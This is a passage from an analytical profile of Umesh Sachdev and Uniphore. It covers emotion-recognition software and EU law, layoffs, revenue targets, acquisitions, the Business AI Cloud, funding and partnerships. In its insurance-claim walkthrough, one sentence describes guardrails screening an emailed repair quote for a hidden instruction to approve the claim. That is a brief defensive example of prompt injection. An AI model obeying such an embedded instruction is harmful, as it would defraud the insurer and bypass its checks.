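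Sachdev told Dol (2021), in *Why Every Customer Service Rep Will Soon Have an AI Assistant*, that Uniphore was training the software on people of different ages, races and genders from more than 20 countries, so that it "hopefully has zero bias". Varied training data can help software read different groups equally well, but it does not establish whether a frown means displeasure in any of them.

Uniphore's claims about accuracy varied with the speaker. *Sales Interaction Agent Puts Privacy and Security First* (2022), a Uniphore post that quotes Sachdev, likened Q for Sales to a human brain reading a face-to-face conversation and credited it with "remarkable accuracy". But Patrick Ehlen, Uniphore's vice-president of AI, told Raconteur that no AI system could read a person's internal emotional state with a high degree of accuracy, and called it "an unreliable technology to be making very big,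 critical decisions". He thought it could still help a seller notice when a finance chief in a tiny video window became interested. Neither claim came with an error rate, and Uniphore was still studying whether the product improved sales.

Ehlen's standard would rule out using the technology in hiring, but Sachdev had listed human resources among its uses when he announced the acquisition. Two months later, Bloomberg described how an interviewer could use it to analyse a candidate's face, and called this a controversial area.

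Ehlen acknowledged that some people found AI "somewhat creepy", and Raconteur reported that Q for Sales was opt-in. Uniphore encrypted the recordings and let customers decide how long to keep them. It also promised that "100% of your data belongs to you, the customer". The customer here is the company making the sale, so the promise gave buyers no control over recordings of their own faces.

The launch coincided with public criticism of emotion recognition technology. In April 2022 the news site Protocol reported that Zoom was planning similar features and named Uniphore among the companies already selling them. The campaign group Fight for the Future called the technology "manipulative", "discriminatory" and "pseudoscience", according to Biometric Update's *Reported AI-based emotion recognition by Zoom irks rights advocates*. The American Civil Liberties Union co-signed an open letter asking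 Zoom to stop.

### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

The European Union went further than the campaigners' letter. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines, published two days later, interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not from written text. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that software may observe that a job candidate is smiling but may not conclude that the candidate is happy. The ban covers recruitment, so the interview use that Bloomberg described is now illegal in the EU if the software infers emotions.

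The European Commission's guidelines specifically mention call centres. An employer may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its agents' emotions, such as anger, but may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The rules differ because employers have power over staff, who can hardly refuse.

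Software like U-Assist picks up both the employee's voice and the customer's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines deal with such cases only briefly, requiring that "no employees are being tracked" and that there are sufficient safeguards. A call centre could probably comply by recording the two voices separately and analysing only the customer's tone. Q for Sales is harder to classify, because a corporate buyer on a video call is also at work. But the seller is not the buyer's employer, so the buyer probably counts as a customer.

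The guidelines also seem to allow emotion recognition for training staff, if the results are never shared with the HR department and never affect the employment relationship. The Act itself contains no such exception. Technology's Legal Edge doubts that an employer could easily prove that a sales team's scores had no influence on pay or promotion.

The Act classes emotion recognition systems outside the ban as high-risk, which brings further duties. These were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Privacy law already applies. In 2022 the Hungarian data regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken it by analysing the emotions of customers and employees on calls, and ordered the bank to stop.

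The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $150 million of revenue, 7% is $10.5 million, so the maximum would be €35 million, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue.

### The job cuts of 2022

Four months after the Series E, Uniphore dismissed about 35 people. In mid-December it reportedly cut another 10% of its workforce of almost 760, according to Outlook Start-Up's *Uniphore Technologies lays off 10% of global workforce* (2023). The two cuts total about 110 jobs in the year of its largest funding round.

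The details come from one anonymous source, who said the December cuts eliminated almost all of the recruitment, marketing and employee-engagement staff in India, several American teams and some product engineers. Uniphore closed its Vietnamese business and was winding down Singapore, Saraogi's base since 2017. It also shelved a product called Beehive. The source blamed lavish spending, including a sales event in Mexico for more than 200 employees, and slow payment. Installation took two to six months, and many customers would pay only once it was finished.

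The cuts seem to reflect hiring for faster growth than Uniphore achieved, rather than a cash emergency like that of 2018 and 2019. If an employee cost $150,000 a year on average, losing 76 people saved about $11 million a year, a small sum beside the $400 million round. The company also cut recruiters, as one would expect of a business that has stopped adding staff.

The source also claimed that Q for Sales had no paying customers. Sachdev did not answer Outlook Start-Up's email before publication, and neither he nor Uniphore appears to have addressed the claim publicly since. The claim is plausible, since the product was less than a year old and Uniphore was still testing whether it worked. But the source also said that Uniphore's other products had few buyers, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 100 large companies, including Allstate and DHL, that supplied most of its revenue.

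Later evidence shows that people used Q for Sales, but not that they paid for it. In G2's *Sales Interaction Agent Reviews*, which uses the product's later name, a user praises its insight into his calls. Uniphore's reply mentions his "CSM", the customer success manager whom software companies assign to clients. But Uniphore also offered a version through Zoom's app store that was free for the first six months.

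### Sachdev's $100 million forecast

In January 2020, Sachdev had set two targets for Uniphore, a $1 billion valuation and $100 million in revenue. The company reached the first about six weeks late, counting from the end of 2021, with a valuation of $2.5 billion. The revenue target took longer, and the measure of revenue kept changing.

| Date | Statement by Sachdev or Uniphore | Measure |
|---|---|---|
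| January 2020 | $100 million by next year | Revenue |
| March 2021 | $100 million in the year to March 2022 | Contracted ARR |
| June 2021 | "Going to cross" $100 million | Revenue |
| February 2022 | On track for $100 million this year | ARR |
| November 2023 | More than $150 million | ARR |

Contracted ARR is the easiest of the three to reach, because it includes subscriptions that customers have signed for but not yet started. Installations took months and customers paid only at the end, so revenue could come long after a contract was signed. But Sachdev was still describing $100 million as a target in February 2022, so he had missed the original date by any of these measures.

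The November 2023 figure comes from Peak XV's interview, in which Anandan said ARR had grown from $8 million to more than $150 million in six years, and Sachdev agreed. That is compound growth of about 63% a year. If the $8 million dates from Sachdev's move to California around the end of 2018, the period was closer to five years and the rate about 80%. Some of this growth came from acquisitions, since Jacada and Red Box had their own customers, but Uniphore has not said how much.

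If ARR had grown at a steady 63% from late 2017, it would have passed $100 million in early 2023. Sachdev told Ghosh in the same 2020 interview that two years earlier the company had expected to need five years to reach $100 million, which would have been about 2023, but that he then decided it could be done by 2021.

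## Uniphore's business AI platform and Sachdev's role today, 2024 to 2026

In the Peak XV interview where he agreed to the $150 million figure, Sachdev also said that the architecture used by Uniphore and other sellers that built their own models was "out of date at this moment". Before ChatGPT, he said, companies bought AI inside programs that did one job for one department. A sales team bought Gong, and a call centre bought Uniphore. AI had since become a matter for the board, he said, and chief information officers (CIOs) were taking over the spending. They wanted to pick a few models for the whole company and have every application use them.

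He saw another danger in selling to single departments. Microsoft and Google sign large customers to agreements worth tens of millions of dollars, with penalties for spending less than they committed. A CIO therefore has good reason to replace a department's other software with products from Microsoft's or Google's app store, though a platform the CIO had chosen would be safer from being replaced.

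Sachdev then made a forecast. Within three years, he said, AI models would become commodities, because open-source models were catching up with the best commercial ones. The lasting advantage would be exclusive data that rivals could not buy or steal. His example was Tesla, whose cars collect driving data that no other carmaker has. (Peak XV dates the talk to November 2023. Sachdev mentions in it that Salesloft had just bought Drift, a deal of February 2024, so the talk may be a few months younger.)

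The Tesla example does not fit Uniphore well. Tesla collects its own data, but the data in Uniphore's software belongs to Uniphore's customers, and so does any advantage that comes from it. Sachdev could sell those customers a faster way to use their data. He said that a consulting firm such as Accenture needed about 18 months to adapt a model to an insurer's data and older computer systems, and that anyone who could do this faster would still have an advantage.

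### Four purchases

Uniphore announced on 5 December 2024 that it was buying ActionIQ and Infoworks, according to its *Press Releases*. ActionIQ sold a customer data platform, which combines what a business knows about each customer, such as purchases and website visits, into one profile. According to Inc42, Infoworks automated data pipelines, the programs that fetch data from one system, clean it and deliver it to another. Both deals follow from Sachdev's argument, since they gave Uniphore tools for reaching data that only its customers had.

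Uniphore then acquired Orby AI and Autonom8 in August 2025. Orby worked on large action models, which operate other software by clicking and filling in forms, according to Indian Startup News' *Business AI company Uniphore acquires Orby AI and Autonom8*. Sachdev said in CNBC-TV18's *Uniphore eyes rapid customer growth and enterprise AI expansion* (2025) that Orby's process discovery software could identify the manual work a company's staff did, even if nobody had written it down, and pick out tasks to automate. Such knowledge is also exclusive data, and much of it is unrecorded.

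Autonom8 made a low-code editor for designing the steps that AI agents follow, similar to Jacada's tool for call-centre conversations. Autonom8 has less to do with data than the other three and more to do with shortening those 18 months.

### The forecast three years later

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

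Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also become a serious alternative. In November 2026, a report by two Republican committee chairs in the US House named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Sachdev had not expected this; in February, he said in The Morung Express' *India can cross 10 per cent GDP* that developers in Silicon Valley admired Chinese models but that corporate America "just does not want to even talk about" them.

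The best models, however, are not interchangeable. The strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models are some months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful models that they have not released, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026). So Sachdev was right that models are interchangeable at any fixed level of ability, but this does not hold for the most capable ones. The fixed level matters more for Uniphore, because tasks such as reading a repair quote do not get harder every year.

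### An insurance claim in the Business AI Cloud

Uniphore launched its platform, the Business AI Cloud, on 9 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Business AI cloud operator Uniphore gets $260M from Nvidia, Snowflake, Databricks, AMD* (2025) describes the platform's four layers. To see what each layer does, suppose a driver emails her insurer a $2,400 quote for repairing hail damage to her car.

1. **Data.** Her policy is in a cloud database, her past claims are in an old system in the insurer's own building, and the quote is in an email. The data layer does not copy all of this into a new database. It queries each system where it is and fetches only the records about this driver.
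2. **Knowledge.** The policy is forty pages of prose. The knowledge layer has already turned it into facts that software can look up: the policy covers hail, the driver pays the first $500, and an inspector must see any damage above $5,000.
3. **Models.** A language model reads the quote and extracts the amount, the cause and the registration number. Guardrails, which are checks on what goes into and comes out of a model, look for trouble such as a hidden instruction in the email to approve the claim.
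4. **Agents.** One agent confirms that the policy was in force on the day of the storm. Another works out the payment, $2,400 − $500 = $1,900, and a third enters it in the payment system. The insurer sets the order of the steps and decides which claims need a human's approval.

Sachdev prefers to split this work among several agents with one narrow job each, although a single agent could in principle do all of it. The outline of his podcast interview in Prime Venture Partners' *The Holy Grail of Business AI* (2025) includes the heading "One Big Agent Fails but Ten Small Agents Work Better". His reason is what he calls the determinism problem, which is that a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. An insurer, for example, can't pay $1,900 for a claim on Monday and $1,700 for an identical one on Tuesday.

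Splitting the work does not fix this by itself. If a claim takes ten steps and the software gets each one right 98% of the time, it handles only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of claims correctly. Of 1,000 claims, 183 go wrong. The benefit of small steps is that the insurer can check the result of each one. If the checks catch nine errors in ten and pass the claim to a person, 817 claims still go through correctly, 166 stop for a human, and only 17 go through with a mistake. (This assumes that the checks never stop a correct claim.)

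In the podcast's own example, a customer processes 35,000 invoices a week with four people. If they checked every invoice, they would have about 16 seconds for each in a 40-hour week, so they must be handling only the exceptions. If an exception takes five minutes, the four can deal with 1,920 a week, or 5.5% of the invoices. The software in the claims example stops three times that share of claims, so the customer's system must be considerably more accurate, have fewer steps or do less checking.

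As for the 18 months, two of Uniphore's investors say that customers now get new AI projects running in weeks. Because they stand to gain from the company's success, a customer's account would be stronger evidence. In 2022, installing Uniphore's call-centre products took two to six months.

### Small language models and sovereign AI

The model in the third step can be a small language model, which is cheap enough to train and run for a single line of work. A developer usually starts with an open-weight model and fine-tunes it by training it further on examples, such as old claims and the decisions on them.

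Larger language models need more computation because a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per fragment, while one with 400 billion needs 800 billion, fifty times as many. The gap is smaller for large models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Sachdev told CNBC-TV18 that customers might need a large model for difficult reasoning, but that a smaller one on a cheaper chip could be enough for finance or human resources. By June 2026 he was urging companies, particularly in Asia, to move from general models to small specialised ones, according to FutureCIO's *Why SLMs are reshaping enterprise AI* (2026).

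His own forecast weakens this case a little. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, a fifty-fold saving disappears in about 18 months, unless the customer keeps fine-tuning newer models.

Uniphore took the idea furthest in Marketing AI. *Uniphore Launches Marketing AI* (destinationCRM, 2026) reported the launch on 18 August. The product fine-tunes a small model, called a "digital twin", on each shopper's behaviour and uses the twins to predict how much revenue a campaign will bring in. Sachdev said in Martechvibe's *Uniphore Introduces Marketing AI* that with the twins, "the forecast becomes the plan". However, a person who buys from a shop six times a year gives a model very little to learn from, so most of any prediction about her has to come from data on similar people. That is close to the segment averages that Uniphore says it is replacing. Martechvibe's article reports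 no test of the forecasts.

Marketing AI is also an example of sovereign AI, in which the customer or its country keeps control of the data and models. Its models are open-weight, and customers can run them on their own computers. Sachdev attributes the demand for sovereign AI to geopolitics, particularly fears that governments will restrict access to AI. He met 50 chief executives and CIOs in Europe and America around the time of the 2025 funding round. According to Uniphore's *Bloomberg's The Pulse with Francine Lacqua with Umesh Sachdev*, he found that European companies wanted AI that did not depend on foreign suppliers and were turning to models such as those from France's Mistral, while American companies preferred OpenAI and Anthropic.

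How much control a customer has depends on the model it chooses. If the insurer runs an open-weight model in its own building, the driver's records stay there. If it connects the platform to an outside model, each request sends the relevant records to that model's supplier, even though the database stays where it is. A European customer that wants independence from America is still buying its platform from an American company, since Uniphore is based in Palo Alto.

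### The Series F at an unchanged valuation

On 22 October 2025, Uniphore (2025) announced a $260 million Series F round. The investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and the data companies Snowflake and Databricks. NEA and March Capital, which had led earlier rounds, increased their investments. The round brought Uniphore's total funding to about $870 million.

Uniphore wrote that it had "priced" the round at $2.5 billion, the same valuation as in February 2022, but did not say whether this included the money raised in the round.

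| If the 2025 figure is | Value before the round | Value after the round | New money's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | $2.24 billion | $2.5 billion | 10.4% |
| Pre-money | $2.5 billion | $2.76 billion | 9.4% |

The 2022 figure was probably post-money. SiliconANGLE and CNBC-TV18 both wrote that the 2025 round took the valuation to $2.5 billion, which suggests that figure was post-money too, but they may have been rephrasing the announcement. If both figures were post-money, investors valued the company before the new money at about 10% less than they had three and a half years earlier. The share price would have fallen further if Uniphore had issued shares in between, for example to its staff.

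Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales in 2025 than in 2022. The 2022 valuation was 25 times the annual recurring revenue (ARR) Sachdev expected, while the 2025 valuation was at most 17 or 18 times ARR, assuming ARR had not fallen below its 2023 level of $150 million.

Sachdev said the round was "unlike most fundraises" because leading AI and data companies had joined the financial investors, and that this confirmed Uniphore as the leader in business AI. Gerry Murray of the research firm IDC told SiliconANGLE that direct competitors rarely back the same company, so their doing so showed wide agreement that businesses needed such a connecting layer.

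Another, simpler explanation is that Nvidia and AMD, which sell the chips that run AI models, and Snowflake and Databricks, which store the data the models use, all gain if Uniphore persuades large companies to run more AI. None of them would want a rival to be Uniphore's only partner. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, who was more cautious than Murray, said that Uniphore had prominent backers but still faced many competing platforms, in "a battle that requires a lot of money".

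On Bloomberg, Sachdev discussed fears of an AI bubble and said a stock-market listing would depend on better conditions for technology companies. He told CNBC-TV18 that going public was a goal for "some point in the future". In February 2026 he was still watching the markets. The following autumn was a poor time to list by that standard, as the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

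### Partners, customers and bookings

Uniphore had about 870 employees in 2025, too few to install its platform at thousands of large companies. In 2026 it turned to consulting and IT-services firms, the kind of business whose 18-month projects Sachdev had criticised. Uniphore announced four of the partnerships below between January and May. Futurum's *Tech Mahindra and Uniphore Build an Agentic AI Factory* (2026) describes the fifth.

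| Announced in 2026 | Partner | What the partner does |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | KPMG, accounting and consulting | Builds agents for its own work and for clients |
| 2 February | Cognizant, IT services | Develops and installs software, first for life sciences and banking |
| 10 March | Rackspace, cloud hosting | Runs the platform on private cloud servers |
| 5 May | LTM, IT services | Uses the platform in its own BlueVerse range |
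| 27 August | Tech Mahindra, IT services | Builds agents and small models, first for finance and retail |

KPMG was already using the platform for procurement and finance when it appeared in the Series F announcement. In the Cognizant deal, Uniphore supplies the platform for fine-tuning the models and Cognizant handles delivery to clients, according to AI Spectrum India's *Cognizant and Uniphore Partner to Deliver Smarter Domain-Specific AI for the Enterprise*. The KPMG and Rackspace partnerships both include charging by outcome. If that means a fee for each claim settled or invoice processed, Uniphore will again be charging something like the transaction fees of its rural years, though presumably more than the 50 paise it charged then.

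Sachdev and Uniphore have given different customer counts. Sachdev gave 1,600 in the Peak XV interview and about 2,500, including 200 of the Fortune 500, in an interview published on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, a press release from Uniphore (2026) said "more than 2,000". The two 2026 figures are compatible, and the lower one is probably outdated standard text. Both come from the company, and neither separates customers on the new platform from those using only an older call-centre product. In October 2025, Sachdev was aiming for 4,000 customers within a year. Uniphore's *Our Team* page still lists more than 2,500, so he appears to have missed that target by a wide margin.

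A biography of Sachdev on the Milken Institute website says that Uniphore is "approaching $1B in bookings" and growing by about 100% a year. The institute says that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them. Bookings are the value of signed contracts, including years that customers have not yet paid for. If every customer signed for five years, $200 million of annual recurring revenue would produce $1 billion of bookings. The biography doesn't say whether the bookings cover one year or the company's whole history.

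The 100% growth figure can't describe ARR over the whole period since the Peak XV interview. If ARR had doubled every year from $150 million, it would have reached about $600 million by the Series F, and investors would have valued a company doubling its sales every year at only about four times ARR. The figure more likely refers to bookings or a single good year.

### Sachdev's work and opinions

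Sachdev is still chief executive, and selling takes up much of the job. He told Peak XV that $75 million of Uniphore's $150 million in sales came through relationships. He said he had gone through five to ten heads of sales since moving to America, so many of those relationships are probably his own. Uniphore says he advises the CIOs of Fortune 500 companies and holds patents in speech recognition, voice biometrics and AI systems that work across separate stores of data. He also mentors young founders through a non-profit, StartUp Connect.

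His public statements about AI are very optimistic. Before a government AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he predicted that India's economic growth would probably pass 10% within two years if the country concentrated on adopting AI. He said he would not be surprised if American growth reached 6% or even 7%, a rate the United States last achieved over a full year in 1984. He also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, although the customer that uses four people to handle 35,000 invoices a week presumably needed more people for that work before.

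Sachdev said AI "certainly cannot be left fully unchecked", but that too many rules would widen the gap between rich and poor. His company has an interest on both sides, because rules on privacy and data storage locations help it sell a platform that leaves data in place, while rules on what agents may do could make the platform harder to install.

### Recognitions

In 2016, Time magazine named Sachdev one of its Next Generation Leaders for "building a phone that can understand almost any language". Uniphore made software rather than phones. The software ran on computers that callers reached by dialling an ordinary number, and it handled about 25 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. That was a respectable number for Uniphore's purposes, since India's constitution lists only 22 languages for official recognition. The word "understand" also overstated what the banking service could do, because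 callers had to use permitted phrases, but it was a fairer description of the newer Akeira.

In the same year, MIT Technology Review put him on its Indian list of technology innovators under 35. The Economic Times included him in its 40 Under 40 list of young business leaders.

SiliconANGLE Media named Sachdev AI Innovator of the Year in its CUBEd Awards on 24 February 2026, his most recent award. The citation credits him with helping large businesses move from AI experiments to results, and with bringing together partners and investors such as Nvidia and KPMG. A panel of analysts, influencers and technologists judged the entries, so he competed only against people who had entered or been entered by their companies.
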